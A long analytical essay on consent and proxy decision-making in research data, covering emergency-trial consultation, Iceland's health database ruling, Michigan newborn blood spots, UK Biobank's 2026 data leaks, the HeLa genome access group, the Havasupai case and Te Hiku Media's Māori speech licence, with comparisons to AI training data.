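*Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*, an account of a trial outside the United States, states that consultation is not a proxy for consent and cannot make an unethical study ethical. The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough, or what a board should do with survey results. A sceptic could fairly ask whether a meeting that nobody attends and a wristband that nobody knows about protect anyone.

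Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, argue for consultation in trials under the minimal-risk waiver as well, where US rules do not require it. They argue that asking people shows them respect, and that researchers who know they will have to justify a study in public may design it more carefully. In an ordinary trial, researchers learn that something is wrong when many people refuse to join. Under a waiver nobody has the chance to refuse, but consultation can provide that warning instead.

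Their example is TiME, a trial of longer dialysis sessions that ran under a waiver. It stopped early because too few patients got the longer sessions. The researchers thought this was mainly because patients disliked staying longer than others at the same clinic. They also thought more consultation might have led to a better design.

The PolyHeme trial is a less encouraging example of consultation. Boards and bioethicists spotted the flaw in the hospital phase, which took some knowledge of the regulation to see. At Duke, most of the residents who came to the meetings approved of the trial. In the sedative trial, comments from the discussion groups led researchers to revise patient documents, their description of the trial, and staff training. These changes improved how researchers talk to people, but there is much less evidence that consultation stops researchers from doing something they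 shouldn't.

Community consultation can stop a trial if a board takes it seriously. According to Grassley, researchers in Oregon suspended their part in the PolyHeme study because they could not get local approval after sparsely attended meetings. Loyola's board approved the study after meetings that were also nearly empty. A board could decide beforehand how many people the researchers must reach, how closely those people should resemble the likely patients, and what level of opposition would send the study back. Feldman and colleagues want standard surveys and a record of what researchers changed in response.

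Boards grant the exception for a whole study. In *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research*, Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025) think this leaves the ethical conflict unresolved. They would protect patients by having the clinician judge whether to use the exception for each one. The clinician can see the patient, but would have little time to think about the decision in an emergency.

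### What does not carry over to model training

Taking part in the PolyHeme trial might have saved an injured driver's life, and the rule required earlier studies to support that possibility. The father in the carers' forum post gets nothing from a model trained on his daughter's account of his illness. She may find the model useful, but it would be just as useful to her without her post in the training data.

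A developer could reasonably reply that training on a post is far less dangerous than receiving an experimental blood substitute, so it doesn't need a direct benefit to balance the danger. But that is an argument for the minimal-risk waiver, and a developer who relies on it can't also cite emergency research as a precedent for imposing serious risks. A developer also doesn't have to act within minutes, as a paramedic does.

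Consultation also requires an identifiable community. Duke enrolled only patients who arrived in Durham County's ambulances, so its staff knew where to hold meetings, even if they could not reach every traveller. A web corpus has no such catchment area. A developer could talk to carers' organisations about health forums and would probably learn something useful, but those organisations could not speak for the people who wrote recipes, court records or football blogs. The emergency rule also assumes that the community supplying the patients stands to gain from better emergency care. Kipnis and his colleagues objected when the hospital phase of PolyHeme seemed to break that link between supplying patients and benefiting from the research. With a general-purpose model, the link between supplying data and benefiting is weak from the start.

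Telling each person afterwards is probably the hardest condition to meet. A hospital has a chart for every patient and can usually find a relative, while a developer often has only a nickname. Developers could more easily copy the public part of the rule by publishing what a corpus contains and whose writing it draws on. But none of the people interviewed in Pittsburgh recalled the trial's general publicity, and nearly half did not remember the enrolment, although staff were supposed to tell every patient or a relative in person. Even if a developer found the daughter, her objection would have little effect on a model already trained on her post, whereas a doctor can stop giving PolyHeme to a patient who objects.

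## Biobanks built from whole populations: Iceland and Michigan

A biobank is an organised store of human samples and linked data kept for research. The PolyHeme trial tested one product and ended within a few years, but a biobank can outlast the people in it, and nobody knows at the start what researchers will use it for. Iceland and Michigan both planned biobanks that would cover almost everyone, without asking them first. Iceland's parliament passed a law before any records were transferred, while Michigan had been storing babies' blood for decades before officials set up a body to govern research on it.

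### The Icelandic database

Iceland's parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act on 17 December 1998. It allowed a licensed company to copy information from the nation's medical records into one central database and use it to study disease, improve treatment and find cheaper ways to run health services. In January 2000 the health minister issued the licence to the Icelandic subsidiary of deCODE Genetics, a biotechnology company. BioNews, a genetics news service, describes the arrangement as giving the company exclusive access to the medical records, family trees and genetic information of all 270,000 inhabitants. Guðmundsson, in *The Icelandic Health Sector Database*, calls it the most controversial undertaking of its kind in the country.

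Much of the scientific appeal came from combining sources. The Act let the company link medical records to separate databases of family trees and genetic data. For example, if asthma was unusually common among the descendants of one eighteenth-century couple, researchers could look for a genetic variant that the affected descendants shared. The medical records alone would not show that these patients were related.

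The company needed the agreement of hospitals and self-employed clinicians to obtain their records, but the Act presumed the consent of patients. People who objected had to notify the health directorate, according to *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by Persónuvernd, the Icelandic data protection authority. About 20,000 people, roughly 7% of the population, had opted out by 2003. That is a lot given that each had to file a form, and it suggests that the public argument over the Act had reached many homes, but it is much weaker evidence about the other 93%.

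The commentary on the bill stated that people were not meant to be able to refuse on behalf of their dead parents, so the records of anyone who had died before the Act would go into the database by default.

### A daughter's objection

Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was born in 1985, and her father died in 1991. In February 2000 her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's medical records, and any genealogical or genetic information about him, out of the database. The Medical Director refused a year later. She sued, and the Reykjavik District Court dismissed the case because it thought she had no standing, according to Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*.

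She won on appeal in *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), where the Icelandic Supreme Court found that she had a privacy interest of her own. Her father's records could reveal hereditary characteristics that she might share, and the state had offered no expert evidence to the contrary. She could not act as his representative, because under Icelandic law a person's rights lapse at death unless a statute provides otherwise, and no statute let a relative exercise his right to opt out.

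Such an inference can be strong. If a man has Huntington's disease, each of his children has a one in two chance of having inherited it, so the diagnosis in his file is also information about a daughter who has never seen a doctor. For most common illnesses, a father's record would change his daughter's estimated risk only slightly. The court did not say how much a record must reveal about a relative before that relative can object.

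This reasoning does not protect a dead person who left no close relatives, and it would let a daughter block a use that her father might have welcomed. Two of the father's sons had agreed in writing to the lawsuit, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when siblings disagree. The same reasoning could apply to the living, because a man's medical record can reveal just as much about his sister while he is alive. If each of them could veto the use of the other's records, a database of a whole population would be very hard to build.

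### Coding as protection

The state also argued that nobody would be able to identify the patients from their records. The Act required one-way encryption of personal identifiers, a calculation that turns an identity number into a code and is practically impossible to reverse. The same number always produces the same code, so new entries can be linked to a patient's old ones. In a country of 270,000 people, however, anyone able to encode every identity number could make a table matching codes to people, so security depends heavily on who controls the encoding. The Act assigned the final round of encoding to the data protection authority. The district court, which sat with an expert assessor, had found that the method could be made secure, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

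The judges were more worried about the information that would go in uncoded. The licence implied that the database would hold coded identity numbers and leave out names and exact addresses. But the law did not rule out including a patient's age, municipality, marital status, education and profession together with the disease. The court thought that these details, in some cases even one alone, might be enough to identify someone. For example, a fishing village may have only one divorced 58-year-old vet with multiple sclerosis, and her neighbours could recognise her from those details.

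The Act also did not specify what questions the company could put to the database or what form the answers would take. The state assured the court that answers would be purely statistical, but it had not yet issued any rules requiring this. Three bodies were to supervise the database, and the minister could attach conditions to the licence. The court ruled that none of this could replace definite rules in the statute, since the supervisors would have no firm standard to apply and officials could change the conditions later. A company's own policy on training data would fall even further short of that standard, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

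The judges wrote that giving a private company medical records without the patients' explicit consent, as presumed consent allowed, did not necessarily violate the constitution. But the legislature then had to make sure, as far as possible, that nobody could trace the information to individuals, and it had not done so. Ragnhildur could therefore keep her father's records out.

The company had not started compiling the database when the court ruled, and it never did. Iceland is therefore a good case for judging what a parliament may authorise on behalf of absent people, but it provides no evidence about whether the safeguards would have worked.

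### Michigan's blood spots

Hospital staff in Michigan prick each newborn's heel within hours of birth and collect five or six spots of blood on filter paper. The state health department tests the blood for more than 50 conditions and finds that over 250 babies a year have one of them. Every US state has a similar programme, and few people object because early treatment can save a child's life. Michigan does not ask parents for consent to run the test or to keep the leftover blood.

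According to *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep’t of Health & Hum. Servs* (2025), a ruling on the programme by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the department then sends four or five of the spots to the Michigan Neonatal Biobank, a non-profit corporation that intends to keep them for 100 years. The cards carry a number instead of a name, and only the department can connect the two. Researchers can apply to use the spots. The department also uses them to check its own tests and, with a relative's permission or a legal order, to identify victims of crime.

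Michigan set up the BioTrust for Health in 2009 to govern research on the spots, including millions that it had been storing since the 1980s. A community advisory board was to bring in the public's views, and the state held public meetings and deliberations. Participants broadly supported the research but repeatedly raised concerns about consent. They could influence the terms on which researchers used the collection, but the state had built it before they had any say in whether it should.

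In May 2010 the department began asking parents of newborns for consent to research, though still not to storage. For children born before then, the department treats silence as permission. Their parents, or the children once they are adults, can send in a form to have the spots returned or destroyed, but only if they know the spots exist. The department keeps the child's test results and other data even after it returns or destroys the spots.

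Michigan Public (2023) reported that the new consent form did not disclose that researchers pay to use the spots or that police can access them in some circumstances. It did disclose that parents and their child would most likely not benefit from the research, and that disclosure later helped the state in court.

### The Kanuszewski case

Four parents sued in 2018 on behalf of themselves and their nine children. None of the children's blood spots had gone to researchers, but the families objected to the storage itself and to what the state might do with the spots later. A district court dismissed the case, an appeals panel revived part of it in 2019, and the district judge then found for the families on nearly everything that remained. In 2023, after a five-day trial, he ordered the department to write to the parents and let them choose between giving informed consent and having the blood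 and data returned or destroyed.

The Sixth Circuit reversed this in June 2025. The families had relied partly on parents' right to direct their children's medical care. The judges accepted that right but found that storing a child's blood and doing research on it is not medical care for that child. They supported this by quoting the consent form's statement about benefit. Oddly, the right then gives parents less say over uses of the blood that have less to do with their child.

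The families also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. The court found no search, because checking equipment reveals nothing about a particular child and researchers get the spots without names. It found no seizure either, because the families had not shown a property interest in the blood. Whether Michigan law gives people such an interest is still an open question. The judges noted that "privacy concerns lurk behind" part of the families' case, but that the families had not pleaded a separate right to privacy.

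The blood spots are pseudonymized, although the American court called them anonymized. The department keeps the key, which it needs to identify crime victims from the spots. The Icelandic judges had asked whether anyone could work out who a coded record belonged to. The American judges asked whether the researchers actually learned anything about an identified child, and cited other rulings in which it did not matter that someone could theoretically trace the data. The courts applied different constitutional rights, so their rulings do not strictly contradict each other. But the Icelandic question is the better one for a biobank that plans to keep blood for a century, because identification may become much easier in that time.

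On 23 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case* (2026). The appeals ruling therefore stands, though declining a case does not mean the justices agreed with the result.

The families did obtain one lasting change. The department used to keep one spot from each child in its laboratory in case the family needed it later, for example to diagnose a disease. This was the only storage meant to help the child. In a settlement during the lawsuit, the department agreed to stop doing this and to destroy the spots it had kept for other families. It continued to store spots for research.

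Other states have destroyed research samples. To settle a lawsuit by parents, Texas agreed in 2009 to destroy more than five million blood spots it had kept without consent. Minnesota's supreme court ruled in 2011 that the state's genetic privacy law covered newborn blood samples, and the state destroyed about a million of them in 2014. Destruction gave the parents who objected what they wanted, but it also removed the samples of children whose parents would have agreed to research and who weren't asked about the destruction either.

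### A law beforehand or advice afterwards

Iceland's Act had some advantages as a way of deciding for people who had not been asked. Elected politicians debated it in public, people could opt out before any data was transferred, and a court could test the law against the constitution. A plaintiff aged seventeen or eighteen won such a case against the government. But the vote settled less than it seemed to, because parliament left the most important details to a minister, a licence and several committees. Being elected also gave politicians no special knowledge of what the dead would have wanted.

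Michigan's advisory board had a weaker claim to decide for others. State law already allowed the department to keep the blood and permit research on it. The board could only advise on how to use that power, and parents had not chosen its members. But it could consider questions that a legislature would probably never get to, such as whether a particular kind of study would upset people. The public discussions took place shortly before the department started asking new parents for consent, though the timing alone does not show that they caused the change.

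A state could use both legislation and a review board. Before collection begins, the legislature would decide what may go into a biobank, who may use it and what they may take out. A board with the power to refuse would then judge individual uses. Neither Iceland nor Michigan tried this combination. Developers of AI models are mostly in Michigan's position, because they already hold the data and anyone they consult now can affect only what happens to it next.

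### UK Biobank: half a million people who said yes

UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. *The research relationship*, a study of participants' views on consent, says they gave biological samples, details of their lives, and permission to follow their medical records over time. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, resulting in over 18,000 publications.

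The volunteers gave broad consent, meaning they agreed to a general kind of future research rather than a particular study. UK Biobank's purpose is to support research that improves the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promotes health throughout society. It promised to seek further consent for anything the original consent did not cover. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, recalls the philosopher Heather Widdows's warning that this approach works only if the other safeguards do, because participants are trusting the organisation not to misuse what they gave. One of the main safeguards was an independent ethics and governance council, which UK Biobank has since replaced with an in-house committee.

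UK Biobank decides which uses count as promoting health, a purpose wide enough to leave a lot to interpretation. medConfidential, a British group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, asks in its fierce critique *Moving Parts* whether volunteers expected their DNA and medical histories to go to an undergraduate course in China. The group also complains that in 2024 UK Biobank stopped publishing details of new projects for a year while still approving them. If that is right, volunteers who wanted to leave over a particular use could not have known about it in time. In *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, Caulfield and Murdoch (2017) described continuing disagreement about how much control people keep over donated samples and information. Broad consent did not resolve that disagreement, because it authorises someone else to make the later decisions.

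The volunteers' records from their family doctors caused a further dispute. In February 2026 the government approved access to these for UK Biobank's researchers, as Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported. The participants had agreed to let UK Biobank use their health data. But medConfidential objects that the records would come from a copy that the health service had made in 2020 for use in the pandemic only. UK Biobank has a good answer as far as its own volunteers are concerned, since they said yes. It is a poorer answer to everyone else whose records are in that copy, who had the same promise and may now wonder what it is worth. (England's opt-outs for patient records are a separate arrangement.)

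### The exposures of 2026

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download participants' data to their own computers under a signed agreement to delete it when their project ended. It later built an online platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading it. In 2024 it required nearly all new projects to use the platform, by which time researchers had already downloaded many copies.

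In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly and accidentally posted participants' data on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. According to Rocher and Morley, UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and one file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 people. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, the chief executive assured participants that there was no evidence that anyone had identified them against their will in 14 years. But the *Guardian* had picked out one participant's record using two easily known facts. UK Biobank replied that the participant had cooperated. That cooperation made the test ethical, but an acquaintance who knew the same two facts could find the record without it. A stranger who identified someone would also have little reason to tell UK Biobank.

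A month later, on 14 April, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found over 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or results that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, said that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

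In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's investigation into three listings of data for sale, none of which resulted from hacking. At one Chinese hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data, then put it up for sale. At another, a temporary employee had done much the same. The committee could not fully explain the third listing, and it relied heavily on what the institutions told it about the other two.

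The platform was supposed to prevent such exports. UK Biobank had marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers still needed to export their results, such as tables for a journal article. UK Biobank believes the people involved modified participants' data before exporting it. No system checked whether a file of "results" contained individual records. UK Biobank had started working on an automatic check before the incident and planned to introduce it in early 2027. In the meantime, it relied on training and on researchers keeping their word.

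Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. The files contained no names or addresses. The committee judged that the incident was contained quickly, which is probably fair for these three listings. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential points out that the review's terms of reference left out more than 500 other occasions on which participants' data had appeared online. The committee did recommend an effort to remove old downloads from researchers' computers, with audits. It also recommended outside research into how easily someone could identify participants, including with next-generation AI models.

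Murray stressed that the data came only from people who had given "explicit consent", knowing that researchers around the world would share it. This is true, but they had agreed to approved health research, not to the sale of their data on a second-hand marketplace. Their consent made it legitimate to collect the data, while control over its use depended on contracts with institutions in dozens of countries and on whether each researcher kept a password private.

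UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers in April. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins told them to expect phased access from September. But on 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. The closure stopped honest researchers from working on diseases that the volunteers had joined to help cure.

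The committee acknowledged that telling the volunteers took longer than it should have. The first emails went out on 28 April, two weeks after the warning, and letters followed from 1 May. UK Biobank could write to only about 425,000 people. Some 57,000 participants had died since joining, 9,000 had no valid contact details, and 10,000 had asked not to be contacted again but were content for research to continue. About 2,000 had withdrawn completely. More than one in eight of the original volunteers are now dead or untraceable, though all of them could answer when UK Biobank first asked.

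Living participants can still withdraw, and relatively few did so after the incident. If they withdraw, UK Biobank can stop supplying their data to new projects, but it cannot recall a file that someone has already copied and passed on.

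## Families and peoples as representatives: the HeLa genome, the Havasupai and Māori speech data

The Icelandic court gave a daughter only the right to keep her dead father's records out of a database. Descendants of Henrietta Lacks have had a larger role since 2013, as members of a committee that reviews requests to study the genome of cells from her tumour. In Arizona, members of the Havasupai tribe went to court over research on their blood, and in New Zealand a Māori broadcaster decides who may train software on its recordings of the Māori language. All of them have a tie to the people in the data that an ethics board lacks, but it is not obvious how much authority that gives them.

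### The HeLa genome

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took a tumour sample from Henrietta Lacks, a 31-year-old Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking or telling her, which was normal then. She died later that year. Her cells, which scientists called HeLa, were the first human cells to keep growing indefinitely in a laboratory. By 2013 more than 75,000 papers mentioned them. Her family learned about the cells only in 1973, when a scientist wanted samples of their blood. Scientific American's *Deal Reached with NIH over Henrietta Lacks' Cell Line* reports that when her daughter Deborah asked a leading geneticist about the cells the following year, he autographed a textbook he had written and told her that it contained everything she needed to know.

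On 11 March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Germany published the genome of a HeLa cell line and put the full sequence online. The team broke no law or rule. The laboratory's press release stated that nobody could infer anything about Lacks or her descendants from the data. Akyüz, Goisauf and colleagues (2023) recount in *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments* that the geneticist Yaniv Erlich called this a lie on Twitter, and that the laboratory changed the text to acknowledge that such predictions were possible. A tumour's DNA differs from the patient's inherited DNA, and HeLa cells have gone on mutating for decades, but much of the inherited sequence remains. If Lacks carried one copy of a harmful variant, each grandchild would have about a one in four chance of carrying it too.

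The family objected through Rebecca Skloot, who had written a book about them, and the team took the data down within days. By then *Nature* was about to publish a more detailed HeLa genome from an American team funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The paper's reviewers had not raised privacy either. Francis Collins, then NIH director, met members of the family three times over the next four months, and a genetic counsellor explained to some of them what the sequence might reveal.

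In *Biospecimen policy*, Hudson and Collins (2013) list the options they discussed with the family: NIH could make the sequence freely available, release it case by case to researchers who accepted certain terms, or withhold it. NIH would have struggled to support withholding it. Collins also told the family that keeping the data locked away was impossible, because public databases already held HeLa data equivalent to about 400 genomes, and thousands of laboratories could sequence the cells again. Some relatives asked about money, but direct payment was not on offer. The family members at the talks unanimously chose case-by-case release. They had a real say in the terms, but NIH had set the options, and the family could not have stopped the research.

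### How the access group works

A request to use the HeLa genome goes through these steps:

1. A researcher applies through dbGaP, an NIH database of genetic data. The application describes the project in a paragraph or two, adds a summary for lay readers, and states any plans to publish. It must also state whether the work could reasonably lead to a patent or a commercial product.
2. NIH staff check that the application is complete and ask for clarification if it is not.
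3. The HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group judges whether the project fits the terms of the agreement.
4. The group reports its finding to a committee that advises the NIH Director. The committee makes a recommendation, and the Director decides.
5. An approved researcher may use the data for one year and must report on what came of it. At the end the researcher destroys the data, apart from the minimum needed to back up published results.

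NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013, last updated January 2025) also forbids researchers to sell the data, pass it on or try to contact the family. Anyone who publishes results must acknowledge Henrietta Lacks and her relatives and state that doctors took the cells without her knowledge or consent.

The working group began with six members, two of them from the family. By December 2024 it had eight, plus an executive secretary (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024, *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD*). Three were from the family: David Lacks Jr., Jeri Lacks-Whye and Veronica Robinson. The others were mostly scientists, along with a bioethicist. One chair came from NIH and the other from Google and YouTube.

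The group's power to refuse is narrow. The agreement permits research on any health or biomedical question, so the family members have no grounds to reject a medical project just because they dislike it. The group does ask whether a project aims to determine the ancestry or population origins of the cells, which *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group* (Manson and Wolinetz, 2020) places outside the permitted research. Applicants may have commercial plans but must disclose them, and the agreement gives the family no share of the proceeds.

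By December 2024 the group had evaluated 98 requests. The Director had approved 91 and refused one, staff had rejected five because the applicants did not answer questions, and one was awaiting a decision. That request came from the University of Queensland, and NIH's *Summary of HeLa Genome Data Access Request* (2024) sets it out in full. The applicant wanted to reanalyse published data on "jumping genes", pieces of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, to check whether the original findings held up. They expected no product or patent. About two months after the request arrived, the group found the project consistent with the agreement.

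There was only one refusal in 92 decisions, probably both because the terms deter unsuitable applicants and because the group can refuse very little. The process has not been much of an obstacle to research, though that was the usual worry about giving relatives a say. Demand also seems to have fallen to almost nothing. Akyüz and colleagues counted 88 authorised requests by September 2022, so if the two counts are comparable, NIH approved only about three more in the following two years.

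The group never sees most research on HeLa, because scientists can grow the cells without its permission. Greely and Cho also note in *The Henrietta Lacks legacy grows* (2013) that the NIH Director has power only over NIH and the work it funds. Anyone with other funding can sequence the cells and publish the result, and NIH can only urge them not to.

### The estate's lawsuits and the split in the family

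Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued several companies to recover profits from her cells. The laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher settled in August 2023, and the drug company Novartis settled in February 2026. The generic drugmaker Viatris settled in March (Brittain, 2026, *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research*). The estate had accused Viatris of using HeLa cells to test a herpes drug and an antidepressant. The estate's lawyers, Seeger Weiss, describe the Novartis and Viatris terms as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what those claims were worth.

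A suit against Ultragenyx, another drug company, was still going on in March 2026. It alleges unjust enrichment, meaning that the company kept a benefit that in fairness it should give up. The estate alleged that Ultragenyx could not invoke the time limit on such claims, even though the cells date from 1951, because it had never registered to do business in Maryland. ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's 'immortal' cells* reports that the judge accepted this argument for the early stage of the case. In March 2025 she refused to decide the case for the company on the written claims alone (Boardman, 2025, *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*). A verdict could decide whether companies owe the family anything, which the settlements left open.

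The relatives who run the estate are not the ones who made the agreement with NIH. *Henrietta Lacks' family wants compensation for her cells* (McDaniels, 2017) reports that Henrietta's eldest son, Lawrence, said he was her executor and the agreement was invalid. His son Ron told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2017) that Skloot had interfered in the 2013 negotiations without Lawrence's approval. Ron Lacks is now the estate's personal representative and the plaintiff against Ultragenyx. Jeri Lacks-Whye, who sits on the working group, said in 2013 that the family did not want to dwell on money, and that her father felt compensated by knowing what his mother's cells had done for the world. The unanimity that Hudson and Collins reported was therefore only among the relatives who took part.

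### The Havasupai and group harm

Around 1990, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University, hoping for help with type 2 diabetes. In 2003 they learned that scientists had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, as Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* recounts. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia, which Arizona State publishes, calls all three subjects highly taboo in Havasupai culture.

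Consent forms made the dispute harder to judge. Couzin-Frankel (2010) reports in *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* that some people had signed forms that allowed broad study of their blood. Therese Markow, who collected the samples, has denied any wrongdoing. But people who give blood because their relatives are ill with diabetes will reasonably understand the research to be about diabetes, whatever else a form permits.

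Much of the damage was group harm, which falls on people because they belong to a group, even if they gave no sample. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai affects how outsiders see every Havasupai, and removing donors' names from the samples doesn't prevent this because the paper still names the tribe. A donor also could not have consented to this harm for everyone else. According to SACHRP's account of US practice, most ethics boards would leave this harm out of their review.

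The migration research shows that such harm can arise even when the science is sound. A student used the samples in a thesis to argue that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia across the Bering Strait. Havasupai tradition places their origin in the canyon, and The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* describes that tradition as the source of the tribe's sovereignty and its claim to be the canyon's guardian. The tribe was unlikely to lose any land because of a thesis, since the reservation rests on federal law. But the researchers had used the Havasupai's blood to contradict their account of who they were, without asking whether anyone wanted the question studied.

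A geneticist could answer that a people should not be able to forbid research because they dislike the results, and that evidence about ancient migration belongs to everyone. This is a good argument against letting a tribe suppress findings, but a weaker one for using these samples, because researchers had other evidence about the settlement of the Americas and the donors had given their blood for something else.

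Tribe members sued in 2004. They alleged harm to the tribe's cultural and religious privacy as well as to individuals, according to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*. A trial court dismissed the suit, an appeals court reinstated it, and on 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each. It also agreed to return the blood and to support a school, a clinic and scholarships for the tribe, though accounts differ on whether it would pay for the buildings or help raise the money.

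Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a tribe has a legal claim of its own for this kind of harm. Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the case left a difficult question open for genetic research. The dispute also harmed other tribes. Ron Whitener, a specialist in Native American law quoted in *NAM* (2012), said that some tribes wanted to stop working with genetic researchers altogether, although their members need research on persistent health problems.

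### Te Hiku Media's recordings

The Havasupai got their blood back only after researchers had published the studies, whereas Te Hiku Media kept control from the start by collecting the data itself. Te Hiku is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi, or Māori tribes. It has decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo, the Māori language, and many of those elders have died. Te Hiku wanted software to transcribe the archive so that learners could search it, but in the late 2010s no technology company offered good speech recognition for te reo.

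Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with the correct text. In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which people and community groups recorded themselves reading sentences aloud on a website. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases, or roughly 310 hours of speech. The first model transcribed about 86% of te reo words correctly. By 2024 Te Hiku had reached 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes te reo and English.

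Lionbridge, an American firm that supplied training data to technology companies, offered about US$45 an hour for recordings of te reo. At that rate, Te Hiku's whole collection would have earned around $14,000. Te Hiku refused, arguing that Māori would otherwise end up paying foreign companies for services built from their own language, which New Zealand schools had once punished children for speaking.

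Te Hiku wrote its own licence instead of releasing the recordings under an open one. An open licence gives everyone the same rights, but a large company can do far more with free data than a village school can. Te Hiku's licence is based on kaitiakitanga, a Māori idea of guardianship, so Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them. It gives access only to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku has a lot of discretion in applying these terms. A university that builds a free dictionary would probably qualify, whereas a company that sells surveillance tools would not.

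The licence binds people who ask Te Hiku for data, but others can still find te reo elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. By OpenAI's count, this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times as much as the competition had produced, although automatic sorting may have mislabelled some of it. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission.

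### The CARE principles

Te Hiku's licence is one local form of Indigenous data governance, the idea that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, promotes four principles for such governance, known as CARE, which Indigenous scholars and their colleagues published in 2019. They were responding to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not specify who should benefit.

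Collective benefit, the first principle, means that the community the data comes from should benefit from its use. Authority to control means that the community should decide how others collect and use the data. Responsibility means that people who work with the data must show how they support the community, for example by training its members or strengthening its language. Ethics means putting the community's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later uses that nobody has planned yet. It also means judging harm from the community's point of view, which would have covered the Havasupai complaint about the migration thesis.

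The HeLa agreement would do rather poorly by these standards. Three relatives have a voice in decisions, but the NIH Director has control, and the family receives no benefit beyond an acknowledgement. Te Hiku does better because it holds the recordings and uses them for te reo. However, CARE has no enforcement mechanism of its own and does not specify which body holds the authority to control. For te reo, it could be a broadcaster, an iwi, a national language body or the speakers.

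### Why relatives or a tribe should speak for anyone

The usual reason for letting relatives represent someone, that they knew the person, hardly applies to Henrietta Lacks, who died at 31, long before anyone could sequence a genome. Her grandchildren on the working group have no memory of her. Their better claim is a privacy interest of their own, the kind of claim that succeeded in Iceland, but it weakens with each generation as the descendants share less of her DNA.

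The estate's claim to profits rests on inheritance instead, so each branch of the family could in principle be right about its own matter, but the two matters overlap. The estate asked a court to bar Viatris from using HeLa cells without its permission, while relatives on the working group were helping researchers get HeLa data. The published terms of the NIH agreement contain no procedure for such a dispute. NIH could have invited the executor in 2013, or asked the descendants to elect their representatives. Either step would have taken longer and might not have produced agreement, but it would have given the family's representatives a clearer mandate.

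A tribe has an advantage here, because it usually has a government that members can vote out. It can also claim a stake that no individual has, such as the group's reputation. But its leaders may override their own members. A Havasupai woman whose son had schizophrenia, for example, might have wanted the research that others found offensive. Requiring permission from both the tribe and the individual would protect members who want to stay out, but not those who want to take part when the tribe refuses. Researchers could include those members' samples in a larger study and agree not to report results by tribe, which would avoid much of the harm to the group.

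Te Hiku's mandate is more mixed. The readers in its competition could be asked and chose to contribute, so Te Hiku is keeping a promise to them. It has a weaker claim to speak for the elders in its archive, who agreed to be on the radio before such software existed, and a weaker claim still to speak for te reo as a whole. In the 2018 census, about 186,000 people said they could hold a conversation in te reo, and the 2,500 readers are little more than 1% of that number. Te Hiku can reply that its licence covers only the recordings in its care, and that five iwi can call it to account. But its duty to the speakers, unlike a legal trustee's, rests largely on custom and reputation.

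NIH insisted that the HeLa agreement set no precedent. Hudson and Collins called the case unique because the cells came from someone who never consented, became the most widely used human cell line, and belonged to a family whom millions know by name. Fame is an odd basis for a right, since without Skloot's book the Lacks family would have had the same genes and grievance but probably no seats. In the same article, Hudson and Collins wrote that non-identifiability was "increasingly illusory", which undercuts the idea that other families can rely on anonymity.

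The better defence of NIH's position is practical. Greely and Cho argue that nobody can set up a committee for every collection of samples or data. The problem is worse for a web corpus, whose authors form no single community. Software can also sort people into groups that have no name, such as those whose typing suggests early dementia, and people cannot choose a representative for a group they do not know exists.

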